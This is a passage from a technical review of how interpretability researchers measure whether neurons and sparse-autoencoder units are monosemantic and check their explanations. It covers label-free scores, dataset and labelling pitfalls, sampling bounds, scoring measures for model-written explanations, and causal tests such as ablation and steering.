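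For toxic text, a standard sparse autoencoder on Llama 3 8B had an $a_0$ of 0.69, a local score of 0.00 and a global score of 0.74. Multiplying $a_0$ by the mean of the local and global scores, 0.37, gives an overall score of 0.26. Averaged over three datasets, the standard autoencoder scored 0.27, and a version that Härle and colleagues trained with the concept labels scored 0.52.

Suppose a network has two neurons that each detect French perfectly and respond to nothing else. Removing one does not reduce accuracy, so the local score is 0 and the total is 0.5, although both neurons are monosemantic. A single neuron that detected both French and Python code would score 1 if the dataset contained no code. A label-free score could therefore disagree with this measure and still be right about how many features a neuron encodes.

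Härle and colleagues also point out that monosemanticity depends on how finely one divides concepts. Their scores for toxicity improved when they removed the best five units instead of the best one, which suggests that different units detect different kinds of toxicity. Yan and colleagues say it is unclear whether monosemanticity has a ground truth at all.

### Tests on networks with known features

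In an artificial task, researchers can avoid this problem by creating the features themselves. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, generated inputs from 512 features, each present with probability 1/64. They compressed each input into 64 numbers and trained small networks, often with 1,024 neurons, to recover the original features.

They then switched on one feature at a time and recorded how strongly each neuron responded. With $h_i(F_j)$ as the response of neuron $i$ to feature $j$ alone, their measure is

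$$r_i=\frac{\max_j h_i(F_j)}{\delta+\sum_j\max\left(0,\,h_i(F_j)\right)}$$

This is the neuron's largest response divided by the sum of its responses to all features. The constant $\delta$ only prevents division by zero. A neuron that responds at 0.8 to one feature and at 0.1 to each of two others scores 0.8, and one that responds equally to five features scores 0.2. Jermyn and colleagues call a neuron monosemantic if $r_i$ exceeds 0.999, so the other 511 features together must account for less than 0.1% of its total response. They say the exact cut-off is arbitrary.

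Networks that solved the task equally well differed greatly in how many monosemantic neurons they had. In the one trained with the highest learning rate, 503 features had one monosemantic neuron each and five had two. The remaining four features had neurons with scores between 0.9 and 0.999.

These networks also allowed a rare check of a label-free indicator against known answers. The monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases, and the polysemantic ones had moderately positive biases. Using Gurnee and colleagues' product of weight norm and bias to find polysemantic neurons in these networks would therefore rank the neurons backwards.

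The Monosemantic Scale would probably do well on the same networks. All features are equally common in the main experiments, and most polysemantic neurons respond to most features, so they are active on nearly every input. A neuron that responds to only one feature would score about 63 when active. This would be an easy test, because the scale's weakness appears when some features are much rarer than others. The networks that Jermyn and colleagues trained on features with very unequal frequencies would be a fairer test.

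Tests against known features have already shown that other plausible measures can rank autoencoders wrongly. Chanin trained 35 sparse autoencoders on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features and checked whether autoencoders whose units matched the true features better also got higher benchmark scores. Scores for sparse probing with one unit had a rank correlation of 0.70 with match quality. The spurious correlation removal benchmark measures how much of a classifier's bias disappears when researchers switch off the units linked to an unwanted feature. With 500 units switched off, its correlation with match quality was −0.64, so autoencoders that matched the true features better tended to score worse.

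*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar failure for reconstruction, which needs no labels. With 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, three autoencoder designs explained 67% to 73% of the variance in the activations but recovered almost none of the features.

### Similarity-based scores

Similarity-based scores have somewhat better support. People mostly agreed with the score of Pach and colleagues. Training autoencoders to raise that score also raised the share of a unit's activating images that came from one labelled class. However, a score can respond to training without ranking existing neurons correctly.

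*Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026) presents a score that needs neither labels nor a separate encoder. Each image is described by the set of autoencoder units it activates. The similarity of two images is the number of units they both activate divided by the number activated by at least one of them. For example, if one image activates units for wings, beaks and feathers and another activates units for wings, beaks and sky, they share two of four units and their similarity is 0.5. A unit's score is the average similarity between pairs of images that activate it.

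Filus and Pokuciński compared this score with that of Pach and colleagues on the same units in 54 autoencoders. The correlation between the two scores ranged from 0.22 to 0.93 and was generally highest for the encoder DINOv3. Unrelated images have an average similarity of only 0.07 in DINOv3, compared with 0.52 in CLIP, where the high average inflates Pach and colleagues' score. The new score is biased towards units whose feature appears in a familiar setting, so a unit for watermarks could still score low.

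They also checked the scores against labelled data by training classifiers on the autoencoders' units, removing the units that mattered most for a class, and measuring how far accuracy on that class fell. Autoencoders with higher average scores generally had larger drops. When they removed one unit, the correlation between average score and drop was between 0.72 and 0.88, depending on the base model and the score. But the check compares whole autoencoders, and those with fewer active units per image tended to have both higher scores and larger drops. It provides little evidence about whether the highest-scoring units within one autoencoder are the monosemantic ones.

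*CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) uses both label-based and label-free measures, but on different models. It studies concept bottleneck models, which predict concepts and then use only those concepts to choose a class. It uses labels to measure purity in models trained with labelled concepts, and measures visual polysemanticity without labels in models that discover their own concepts. The two measures therefore cannot be compared on the same units.

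### An experiment that would decide the matter

*Emergent Hierarchical Monosemantic Neurons from the Group-Contrastive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2026) describes a test close to the one needed. The researchers ranked image neurons without labels, by the similarity between the CLIP embeddings of each neuron's 20 most activating images, and kept the top 20 neurons in each layer. A language model wrote one explanation for each of the 430 neurons from captions of its images. Two language models then compared each caption with the explanation and rated about 83% of the images as fitting.

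This test rightly starts with the label-free score, but 83% is hard to interpret without the same figure for neurons that ranked low. The judges also saw captions of the same 20 images used for the ranking and the explanation, so they could not notice a second feature that activates the neuron less strongly.

A decisive experiment could go as follows:

1. Run a large, varied set of inputs through a network and give every neuron a label-free score. For the Monosemantic Scale, this could be the average of the neuron's highest 1% of scores, because its overall average is always about 1.
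2. Rank all the neurons and draw, say, 100 each from the top, the middle and the bottom.
3. Show judges who do not know the ranking examples from each neuron's whole activation range, and have them count the unrelated features. They should be free to name features that are on no list.
4. Compare the share of polysemantic neurons in the three groups.

If 60% of the neurons were polysemantic in every group, the score would be useless for finding monosemantic ones, even if it had worked well on neurons selected with labels. If the share were 10% in the top group and 90% in the bottom group, researchers could use the score with some confidence in networks of that kind. With 100 neurons per group, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points at most, which is small enough to tell these outcomes apart.

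The groups should also contain neurons that are active equally often. Otherwise, the Monosemantic Scale might succeed or fail only because of how common the features are in that dataset.

Researchers could run a first version without human judges on *SynthSAEBench* (2026), the artificial data that Chanin used. Its features differ greatly in how often they occur, which is the condition most likely to make a score based on rarity misleading. Researchers could switch on each feature alone, calculate Jermyn and colleagues' ratio for every autoencoder unit, and count how many of the top-ranked units respond to more than one feature.

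## What a fixed list of features misses

Testing label-free scores against labelled data makes sense only if the labelled data describe the neurons correctly. Wang and colleagues doubt that they do, because people define features as they please and a network may use different ones. One reply is that every method depends on data somebody chose, since even a label-free score usually needs inputs. Both points are fair, but they concern the list of features and the inputs respectively. When a neuron encodes something other than its label, the cause may be the list, the inputs or the labels, and dropping the list removes only the first of these causes.

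### Inputs without the right contrast

The clearest case of misleading inputs involves neurons that seemed to encode two-word phrases. In a larger corpus, they also fired on many unrelated phrases, such as "International Coven". Gurnee and colleagues had tested each of 21 phrases with 2,000 short texts ending in the phrase and 8,000 ending in a word pair that shares one of its words. The labels were correct. A longer list of features would not have helped either, because the probe looked only at the last token of each text and no text ended in "International Coven".

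Even in the larger corpus, the strongest activations alone were misleading. The researchers found the unrelated phrases for their "prime factors" neuron in 300 million tokens of text. In 10 billion tokens, 16 of the 20 strongest activations were on German words beginning with "Schönhe". Anyone who saw only those 20 examples would probably have concluded that the neuron detects a German word fragment.

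To find neurons for particular sports, Gurnee and colleagues used texts ending in the names of athletes from five sports and compared each sport's players with the other athletes. One neuron picked out ice hockey players, but its average activations for each token in the vocabulary made it look more like a neuron for Canada. Presumably many of the hockey players were Canadian and few of the other athletes were. The list of features did not include "is Canadian", and adding it would have helped only if the texts included enough Canadians in other sports or hockey players from other countries.

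The earlier politician example also shows a problem with the inputs. The dataset includes politicians alongside actors, athletes, journalists, researchers and singers, so it can rule out that a neuron responds to people in general. But it can't rule out that the neuron responds to politics, because that would require political texts that don't name a politician.

A neuron's score also depends on the proportions of inputs in the probing set. One neuron detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score above 0.95, yet less than half of its activations were on paper titles, and the rest were on section titles. This can happen when the probing set contains few section titles. Suppose that a corpus of a million tokens contains 1,000 from paper titles and 1,000 from section titles, and that the neuron fires on 960 of the paper-title tokens and all the section-title tokens. A probing set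 with every paper-title token and 3,000 random others would contain only about three section-title tokens, so the F1 score would be 0.98. On the whole corpus, precision would be 0.49 and the F1 score 0.65.

Again, the labels were correct. Random sampling hid the other activations, and the neuron seems to encode titles and headings in general, which is broader than the feature being tested. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports a similar effect for autoencoder units that respond to a word's first letter. On a sample with equal numbers of tokens from each group, the description "contains the letter" scored 0.78, because such a sample doesn't penalise descriptions that are too broad. On the whole vocabulary, F1 scores were only 0.55 to 0.65.

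Wrong labels were a problem mainly in the programming-language data, where one label covers a whole file even though parts of it are not code. Gurnee and colleagues skipped the first 50 tokens of each file to avoid licence notices. This helped little with HTML and XML files, which often contain plain text throughout, and probes for these two languages were the least accurate.

### Features that nobody listed

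La Rosa and Gilpin describe a case in which the only problem was the list. One neuron in a scene network seemed to respond to shops or shop windows, but ADE20K, the collection of labelled scenes they used, has no label for either. The neuron's best match was "trade name", with an IoU of 0.093. That is more than twice the usual cut-off of 0.04, so the score alone did not show that a label was missing. When they added the missing concepts and had a segmentation model mark them in the same images, the new concepts entered the formula and the IoU rose. But this required someone to look at the images first and notice the shops.

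Some features are hard to list because they have no familiar name. In Pythia 6.9B, Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that fires on every passive verb, but also on neighbouring prepositions and some past participles. Another fires on most verbs, especially infinitives, but not on passive ones. A list based on a grammar book would contain neither feature. These neurons best support the objection that people cannot list in advance what a network encodes.

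Switching to another labelled dataset changes the inputs, the list of features and the labels together. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran Network Dissection on one scene network with two datasets, ADE20K and Pascal. Of the 123 neurons that passed the cut-off with both, 69 got radically different names according to the paper's appendix (60 according to the main text). For example, neuron 239 was named "pool table" with ADE20K and "horse" with Pascal.

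Such a neuron might respond to both things. Ramaswamy and colleagues consider this unlikely, because in all but seven cases neither name reached an IoU of 0.04 on the other dataset. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a neuron that responds to horses cannot score well for "horse" on images that contain hardly any horses. Also, every neuron that got the name "bus" from Pascal scored zero for "bus" on ADE20K, where the label is "autobus", so some zeros may reflect only a difference in wording.

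Unsuitable inputs can also give meaningless names high scores. La Rosa and Gilpin ran ADE20K's scenes through a bird-classification network and got the name "pool table" with an IoU of 0.33. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend probing a network with inputs similar to its training data.

### The interpretability illusion

Letting people describe a neuron in their own words removes the list and the labels, but they can still be misled by the inputs. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran about 625,000 sentences from four corpora through the language model BERT and looked at the ten sentences in each corpus that most activated a given neuron. For neuron 221, these were:

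- questions about the meaning of songs, in a collection of questions from the website Quora
- sentences about historical events, often beginning with a date, in passages from Wikipedia
- sentences about characters taking out an object, such as a document or a business card, in a collection of novels.

Each set suggests a clear meaning on its own, but the three meanings have nothing obvious in common. Across the four corpora, annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

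Two annotators judged each set of ten sentences. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons but only 14% of sets chosen at random, so they were not simply seeing patterns everywhere. However, they also found patterns in 82% of the sets for random directions in BERT's activation space. A consistent pattern in the top examples is therefore weak evidence that a direction means anything in particular.

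Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this mainly by the geometry of the activations. Sentences from different corpora occupy different regions of the activation space, so a simple classifier can usually identify which corpus a sentence came from. Within a region, similar sentences lie close together. The top sentences for any direction tend to come from the edge of a region, where they are often neighbours, so they can look alike even if the direction has no meaning.

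The result does not transfer directly to the neurons in the other language-model studies. Its "neurons" were coordinates of BERT's final hidden state, which has no privileged basis, as Gurnee and colleagues point out. The phrase neurons do have a privileged basis, but they also looked much simpler on a narrow set of inputs than on a broad one.

### Matching as learning in reverse

Yan and colleagues analyze the dependence on inputs mathematically. Naming a neuron means searching for a human label that matches its output, which is the reverse of training a classifier, where one searches for a network whose outputs match a human label. The list of features corresponds to the set of possible networks, and the probing inputs correspond to the training data. Results about how well a trained network will do on new data can therefore be adapted to study how well a neuron's name will match its output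 on new inputs.

Take accuracy as the measure of similarity, meaning the share of inputs on which the neuron and the feature agree. For a single feature, the chance that the accuracy on $n$ random inputs differs from the true value by more than $r$ is at most $2e^{-2nr^2}$. With a list of $|C|$ features, the chance that this happens for at least one of them is at most $|C|$ times as large. Setting this equal to a tolerated risk $\delta$ and solving for $r$ gives

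$$r=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|C|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every measured score on the list is within $r$ of its true value. In that case, the true score of the feature with the highest measured score is at most $2r$ below the best true score on the list, since its measured score could be too high by $r$ and the best feature's too low by $r$.

With 10,000 inputs and 95% confidence, the margin $r$ is 0.023 for a list of 1,000 features and 0.026 for a list of 20,000. Making the list 20 times as long increases the margin only slightly because $|C|$ appears inside a logarithm. The number of inputs matters much more, though halving the margin takes four times as many inputs.

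Rare features are far more expensive under most other measures, because only some of the inputs count. IoU ignores every input on which the neuron is inactive and the feature absent, so $n$ in the formula becomes the number of inputs where at least one of them is present. Suppose that a neuron fires on 50 of the 10,000 inputs, and that a feature is present in 10, including 9 of those 50. With a list of 1,000 features, the margins are:

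| Measure | Inputs that count | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 10,000 | 0.023 |
| IoU | 51 | 0.32 |
| Precision | 50 | 0.33 |
| Recall | 10 | 0.73 |
| AUC | effectively 10 | 0.73 |

Estimating IoU with the same margin as accuracy would take about two million inputs. If the neuron fired on 500 inputs instead of 50, the margin for IoU would fall to 0.10, so IoU needs the most inputs when the neuron's activations and the feature are both rare. The margins for recall and AUC depend on how common the feature is, however often the neuron fires. When Yan and colleagues simulated a feature present in 0.1% of inputs and a neuron active on 5%, recall and AUC had much larger errors than IoU and precision.

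Accuracy is not the best choice despite its small margin, because in the same example a perfect match would score only 0.005 higher than a feature that never occurs, which is much less than the margin. With IoU, they would score 1 and 0, far enough apart to distinguish even with a margin of 0.32.

The bound also compares the chosen feature only with the others on the list. If "shop" is missing, more images will make researchers more certain only that "trade name" is the best available match. The bound also assumes that the inputs are a random sample of those researchers care about. A larger sample of Quora questions would give a better estimate of how neuron 221 behaves on Quora questions, but would not show how it behaves on novels.

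### How stable the names are

Yan and colleagues use the bootstrap to test how stable a neuron's name is. They draw a new dataset of the same size from the probing inputs, allowing repeats, and run the naming method on it. After 100 rounds, they count how often the neuron got each name. A name that appears in nearly every round doesn't depend on a few particular images.

They also report a set of names, adding the most frequent ones until the set covers 95 of the 100 rounds. They derive a lower limit on the probability that this set contains the right feature, but this assumes that the feature is on the list and beats every other candidate by some fixed amount.

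On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, Network Dissection gave more stable names than CLIP-Dissect. A neuron's most frequent name appeared in an average of 79% of the rounds with Network Dissection and 67% with CLIP-Dissect. Network Dissection needed about two names to cover 90% of the rounds, while CLIP-Dissect needed three. CLIP-Dissect's names were more varied and more abstract, including "fostering" and "bibliographic", and they sometimes captured something Network Dissection missed, such as "birding" for neuron 89.

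Yan and colleagues suggest that Network Dissection is more stable because it uses the location of each concept in the image. That cannot be the whole explanation, because CLIP-Dissect was more stable on another network, ConvNeXt, where its most frequent name appeared in 54% of the rounds, compared with 28% for Network Dissection. The abstract names may also come more from the word list than from the method, since Broden's list consists of visible things and is unlikely to include a word like "fostering".

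A neuron's label can be stable and still be wrong, because the bootstrap reuses the same inputs. A neuron for Canada could keep the name "ice hockey player" in every round.

### What this means for label-free scores

Label-free scores avoid the problem of missing feature names, but most can still fail because of the inputs.

The Monosemantic Scale, for example, changes with the mix of inputs. In *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam (2026) studied this kind of dependence in a related measure, using a small language model for code. Wilam generated prompts for 188 elements of the Python language, such as the "for" loop, with variable names, nesting and surrounding code drawn at the rates found in real programs. The measure takes a neuron's average activation on prompts containing the element, subtracts its average when the same word appears in another role, and divides the result by the usual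 spread of the neuron's activations at that kind of position in ordinary code.

Drawing a second set of prompts at the same rates hardly changed the results. Changing the rates shifted them by a median of 2.34 times as much as the second draw. The results also depended on which activations counted as "ordinary". When Wilam calculated the usual spread over broader classes of position, the 5% of neurons with the strongest response to an element overlapped with the original 5% by a median of only 73% to 87%, depending on the classes. The Monosemantic Scale was not part of this test, but it also divides by a neuron's usual spread, without separating kinds of position.

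Similarity-based scores are susceptible to the interpretability illusion. Suppose that ten sentences from each of three corpora activate a neuron equally strongly. Sentences from the same corpus have a similarity of 0.8, and sentences from different corpora have a similarity of 0.1. The neuron scores 0.8 on any one corpus, which makes it look monosemantic, but only 0.32 on all 30 sentences.

Merging the corpora may not be enough for scores that use only the highest activations. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared pairs of corpora, the ranges of a neuron's ten highest activations in each corpus overlapped only 38% of the time. In the remaining cases, all ten top sentences from one corpus activated the neuron more than any sentence from the other, so the top ten from the merged corpora would all come from one corpus. Pach and colleagues' score is less affected because it uses the whole range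 of activations.

Researchers can compute a label-free score separately on several corpora and see whether it changes. If it does, they will find it hard to explain why unless they know what the inputs contain. Wilam could test the effect of different proportions without rerunning the model because every prompt came with labels recording its variable names, nesting and surrounding code.

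## How to check that a neuron has been matched to the right feature

A match between a neuron and a feature predicts which inputs will activate the neuron. If a neuron encodes French, it should activate on French texts and not on others. Testing this requires knowing how active the neuron is on each input and whether the input has the feature. The activations come from the network, but the feature labels have to come from another source, even if the method that proposed the match used no labels.

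Oikarinen and colleagues build a general framework on this observation. They put the neuron's activations on all probing inputs in one list, $a$, and the judgements about the feature in another, $c$. They then show that the checks used in 19 earlier studies are all functions $s(a,c)$ of these two lists. Several checks described in earlier sections fit this form:

| Check | Who or what judges the inputs | Measure |
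|---|---|---|
| Asking raters whether a neuron's top images fit its name | People | Precision |
| Network Dissection | People who drew the masks | IoU |
| INVERT | People who labelled the images | AUC |
| Bills and colleagues' simulation score | GPT-4 | Correlation |
| Running generated pictures of the feature through the network | The image generator | Recall |

The inputs for the check should differ from those that produced the match, because otherwise any coincidence in them counts in the match's favour.

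*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) uses a language model to generate texts similar to those that activate an autoencoder unit, then counts how often the unit fires on them. This estimates recall without a written description of the feature, but it still relies on the language model's judgement of what counts as similar.

### Names that are too broad or too narrow

Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the choice of measure with a neuron for pets. The probing inputs are six pictures, showing a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and the neuron fires on the first three. As mentioned earlier, the paper swaps the names "precision" and "recall", so this table and all later figures translate them:

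| Proposed feature | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Precision gives "animal" the same perfect score as "pet", because every picture that activates the neuron shows an animal. Recall gives perfect scores to "dog" and "cat", because the neuron fires on every dog and every cat. Only IoU gives the correct label, "pet", a higher score than all the others.

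Many real errors are names that are too narrow or too broad. For example, "bird" is too broad for a neuron that responds only to flying birds, while naming a polysemantic neuron after just one of its meanings is too narrow.

Oikarinen and colleagues turned the example into two tests that work for any measure. Both start with a feature that matches a neuron well. The missing labels test deletes half of the feature's positive labels at random, which imitates a name that is too narrow. The extra labels test adds positive labels to random inputs until the feature has twice as many, which imitates a name that is too broad. Either change makes the match worse, so the score should fall. A measure passes if its score falls by more than 0.001 for over 90% of neurons in both tests, on real neurons from image and language models and on simulated neurons that match a feature perfectly.

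Five of the 18 measures passed: Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU and the area under the precision–recall curve, which averages precision over all levels of recall. The results were much the same when Oikarinen and colleagues replaced the random changes with real broader and narrower categories, such as a class of objects and its parent class. They regard the tests as a minimum, so a measure that passes may still have other faults.

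### Why rare features defeat many measures

Most measures that failed did so because of rare features. Suppose that a neuron fires on exactly the 10 inputs out of 10,000 that have some feature. Every measure then starts with a perfect score of 1. The table shows the scores after deleting five of the labels or adding ten wrong ones:

| Measure | Half the labels deleted | Labels doubled |
|---|---|---|
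| Precision | 0.50 | 1 |
| Recall | 1 | 0.50 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| IoU | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Correlation | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Accuracy | 0.9995 | 0.9990 |
| AUC, as in INVERT | 0.9997 | 0.75 |

Accuracy hardly changes because, as in the earlier French example, most inputs count as correct regardless of the few that matter. AUC also hardly changes when labels are deleted, because the five inputs that keep their label still rank above almost all of the other 9,995, and the five that lost it are too few to lower the score much. This helps explain why INVERT tends to choose narrow concepts unless users set a minimum size. A second version of AUC, which treats the neuron's firing as the truth and the label as the prediction, favours broad concepts instead.

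Nearly all the measures can detect the extra labels when a feature is present in at least 10% of inputs. But researchers rarely know in advance how common a neuron's feature is, and training makes the units of sparse autoencoders activate rarely.

Correlation also fails if the sample is badly chosen. To save money, Bills and colleagues scored each explanation on five excerpts that strongly activate the neuron and five random ones. Oikarinen and colleagues tried a similar mixture of 25 highly activating inputs and 25 random ones. In the extra labels test, the score then fell for only 60% of real neurons. In the example above, the chance that 25 random inputs include any of the ten wrongly labelled ones is about 2.5%, and if they include none, the overly broad name keeps its perfect score. Sampling many highly activating inputs is acceptable if the calculation corrects for it, for instance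 by giving the random inputs more weight.

Raters often measure only precision because they then need to judge only inputs that activate the neuron. Measuring F1 or correlation would require them to judge many others, nearly all of which lack the feature. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest having people measure precision on real inputs, measuring recall on generated ones, and combining the two into an F1 score.

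### Neurons whose function is known

The researchers also compared the measures on units with a known function, mostly output neurons that each stand for one class. They scored every pairing of a neuron with a candidate feature and ranked the pairs. The figures below summarise how well each ranking separates correct from incorrect pairs, with 1 meaning that every correct pair ranks above every incorrect one:

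| Measure | Average result |
|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.877 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.867 |
| Area under the precision–recall curve | 0.841 |
| F1 and IoU | 0.814 |
| Recall | 0.804 |
| AUC, with firing as the truth | 0.765 |
| AUC, as in INVERT | 0.757 |
| Precision | 0.672 |
| Correlation on top and random inputs | 0.661 |

F1 and IoU probably do worse than correlation because they require a cut-off for when a neuron counts as firing. A cut-off discards information, and no single cut-off suits all neurons. F1 and IoU beat recall alone only slightly, so this comparison supports correlation more clearly than it supports F1. Hidden neurons may also behave differently from output neurons, which training has pushed towards one class each.

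Cosine similarity has a flaw that neither test exposes. It rates a neuron that is never near zero as similar to any feature that is nearly always present. Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to every activation in one model, a change that the next layer's biases could cancel. The result for cosine similarity fell from 0.90 to 0.04 according to the paper's table (0.99 to 0.01 according to the text), while the results for all the other measures stayed the same. Correlation avoids this problem because it subtracts the averages first.

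### How accurate model-written explanations are

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues measured both kinds of error in GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons. They sampled 300 neurons whose explanations had simulation scores of at least 0.8. To measure recall, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases covered by each explanation, put them into sentences, and checked whether the neuron fired. To measure precision, they searched a large body of text for tokens that activate the neuron and had GPT-3.5 decide whether the explanation covers them.

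Even the best-scoring explanations were only roughly right. Average recall was 0.64 and average precision was 0.50 (this paper also swaps the two names). The average F1 score was 0.56, compared with zero for explanations paired with random neurons. One neuron explained as "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" and in a sentence about Philadelphia, but not in a sentence about Thursday.

The precision figure is somewhat harsh because Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as firing, so an explanation that correctly describes a neuron's strong activations loses points for every weak one. The low recall is harder to excuse, and the original score tends to miss this kind of error. In Huang and colleagues' example, a neuron fires only on "2000" but is explained as "year 2000 and 2001". That explanation gets a perfect score unless one of the five random excerpts mentions 2001.

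Among the 300 neurons, the simulation score and the F1 score had a correlation of −0.1. All the simulation scores lay between 0.8 and 1, so the correlation is weak evidence of how useful the simulation score is over its full range. But it suggests that small differences between high scores are uninformative.

Some explanations are too vague to test properly. More than 30% of the explanations in OpenAI's set contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", where "related food items" might include all Italian food or only pizza toppings. Others name a general category and then a special case, such as "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves it unclear whether a question mark should activate the neuron. A judge has to decide whether such inputs fit the explanation, and the score depends on that decision. A label in a feature dataset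 can be just as vague, but the dataset records whether each input counts as an example of the feature.

*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) separates the possible faults further by giving each description four scores. Clarity compares the neuron's activations on texts generated from the description with its activations on ordinary texts. Responsiveness and purity both use real texts that a language model has rated for the feature. Responsiveness measures whether texts with the feature activate the neuron more strongly than texts without it, and purity measures whether the neuron activates strongly only on texts with the feature. Faithfulness concerns the model's output.

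A single low score can then indicate why a description doesn't fit. For example, one unit responds to the expression "under someone's belt", but its description was "belt". Its purity and responsiveness were high because the real texts that activated it contained the word "belt", but its clarity was low because generated sentences about belts did not activate it.

Puri and colleagues applied the four scores to Choi and colleagues' descriptions of neurons in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Keeping only the 10% of neurons with the highest simulation scores barely improved clarity and responsiveness and made purity worse. Puri and colleagues suspect that the model writing the descriptions had learned to produce ones that score well on simulation but worse on purity.

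### Scores that need no explanation

A high score from a language model judge is supposed to mean that the explanation helped the judge. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Xupeng Chen tested this by looking for rules that do well on the same test items without using the explanation or the text.

The clearest case is a test called fuzzing, in which the judge sees a text with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. Chen examined 1,001 stored test runs for 500 autoencoder units on Neuronpedia, a website that publishes such explanations. The software placed more marks in texts that did not activate the unit (3.6 on average) than in texts that did (1.9). A rule that only counted marks, and was given the number in non-activating texts, was right 96.9% of the time, averaged over the two kinds of text. The language models that read the explanations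 were right 83.8% of the time. On 500 further units, a version of the rule that inferred the number of marks in non-activating texts from the marks themselves was right 90.2% of the time, compared with 84.4% for the language models.

OpenAI's data for GPT-2 XL neurons have a different weakness. The simulation score is one correlation $r$ over all tokens, which Chen splits into two parts:

$$r=r_{\text{within}}\sqrt{(1-B)(1-\hat B)}+r_{\text{between}}\sqrt{B\hat B}$$

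Here $r_{\text{within}}$ is the correlation within excerpts, after subtracting each excerpt's average, and $r_{\text{between}}$ is the correlation between the excerpts' actual and predicted averages. The share of the variance that lies between excerpts is $B$ for the actual activations and $\hat B$ for the predicted ones. If a prediction gives every token in an excerpt the same value, $\hat B$ is 1 and the first term disappears. The remaining term, $r_{\text{between}}\sqrt{B}$, can be well above zero even though the prediction does not distinguish between tokens within an excerpt.

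The files list the five most activating excerpts first. On 400 neurons, predicting 1 for every token in those five excerpts and 0 for every other token scored 0.227 on average, while GPT-4's simulations based on the explanations scored 0.160. GPT-4 did not see the order of the excerpts, so it could not have used this method. Still, a score of 0.2 on such data does not show that an explanation is good.

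Still, there is evidence that the judges use the explanations. When Chen rebuilt the fuzzing items so that the number and position of the marks no longer hinted at the answer, the score of the one original judge that could be rerun changed by only 0.001. In another test, on excerpts cut at random positions, a commercial model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the activations when it got the right explanation and 0.013 when it got another unit's. Chen also did not find that the shortcuts put units in the wrong order. Researchers should therefore report every score alongside the score of the best rule that uses no explanation and the score of the same judge with shuffled explanations.

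The scores of individual units are also unstable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues repeated four automated tests on the same autoencoder units, each time randomly drawing new activating examples from the same texts. In three of the tests, the ten best units from one draw overlapped with those from another about as much as expected by chance, though average scores hardly changed. Detection, in which the judge sees unmarked texts and decides which activate the unit, was the most stable test overall. Fuzzing was unreliable even when the researchers only reworded the explanation. These tests may therefore be adequate for averages over many units, but one score from one draw is weak evidence that a particular neuron is labeled correctly.

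### Fit to inputs and causal role

A description can fit the inputs and still be wrong about what the neuron does. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes an internal state that fires on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", which an explanation interprets as the model deciding to soften bad news. Comparing activations across texts can confirm that the state fires on those words. Researchers have to change the state and see how the output changes to find out whether it has anything to do with softening bad news.

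Three kinds of intervention support different claims:

- *Ablation* shows that the network needs the neuron for a feature if the network then gets worse at handling that feature and nothing else. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls this causal necessity. A lack of effect is weak evidence, as earlier examples showed.
- *Interchange* gives the neuron the activation it had on a different input. If the output changes to suit that other input, the neuron carries information that the network uses.
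- *Steering* raises the activation, often far above its normal level, and examines what the model writes. This shows what the neuron can bring about, though not necessarily what it does at normal levels.

Huang and colleagues used interchange to test GPT-4's explanations. Given "The year after 2023 is", GPT-2 XL continues with 2024. If a neuron represents the year, giving it the activation it had for "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. They designed similar tasks for numbers, verbs, times and places, which together cover about 80,000 of the explanations. They then intervened on progressively larger groups of neurons, starting with those whose explanations mentioned the concept and had the highest scores.

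On most tasks, these groups had no more effect than random groups of the same size. Only the explanations about numbers did better. Neurons chosen because their activations did follow the concept had a much larger effect, and in the first layer the top 20% of them accounted for 80% of the layer's effect. So the neurons matter, but the explanations were a poor guide to which ones. Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the answer. These results count against using the explanations to edit a model, but they do not show that the explanations misdescribe what activates the neurons.

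A description based on inputs can also miss what a neuron promotes in the model's output. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) tested descriptions against both inputs and outputs, for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B and for autoencoder units in several models. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the unit and five that should not, and the description passed if the first five had the higher average activation. This test is lenient because any difference is enough. For the output test, the researchers generated texts by steering the unit and two random ones, and a language model had to pick which of the three sets fitted the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

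Descriptions written from activating texts usually did better on the input test, while those written from the tokens that a unit makes more likely usually did better on the output test, by up to 15 to 30 percentage points. Combining both sources gave the best results overall. For example, one unit activates on text about business and competition and makes words about war more likely, which fits phrases such as "trade war" or "bidding war". For units in the MLP layers, where the neurons are, even the best descriptions passed the output test only 45% to 50% of the time.

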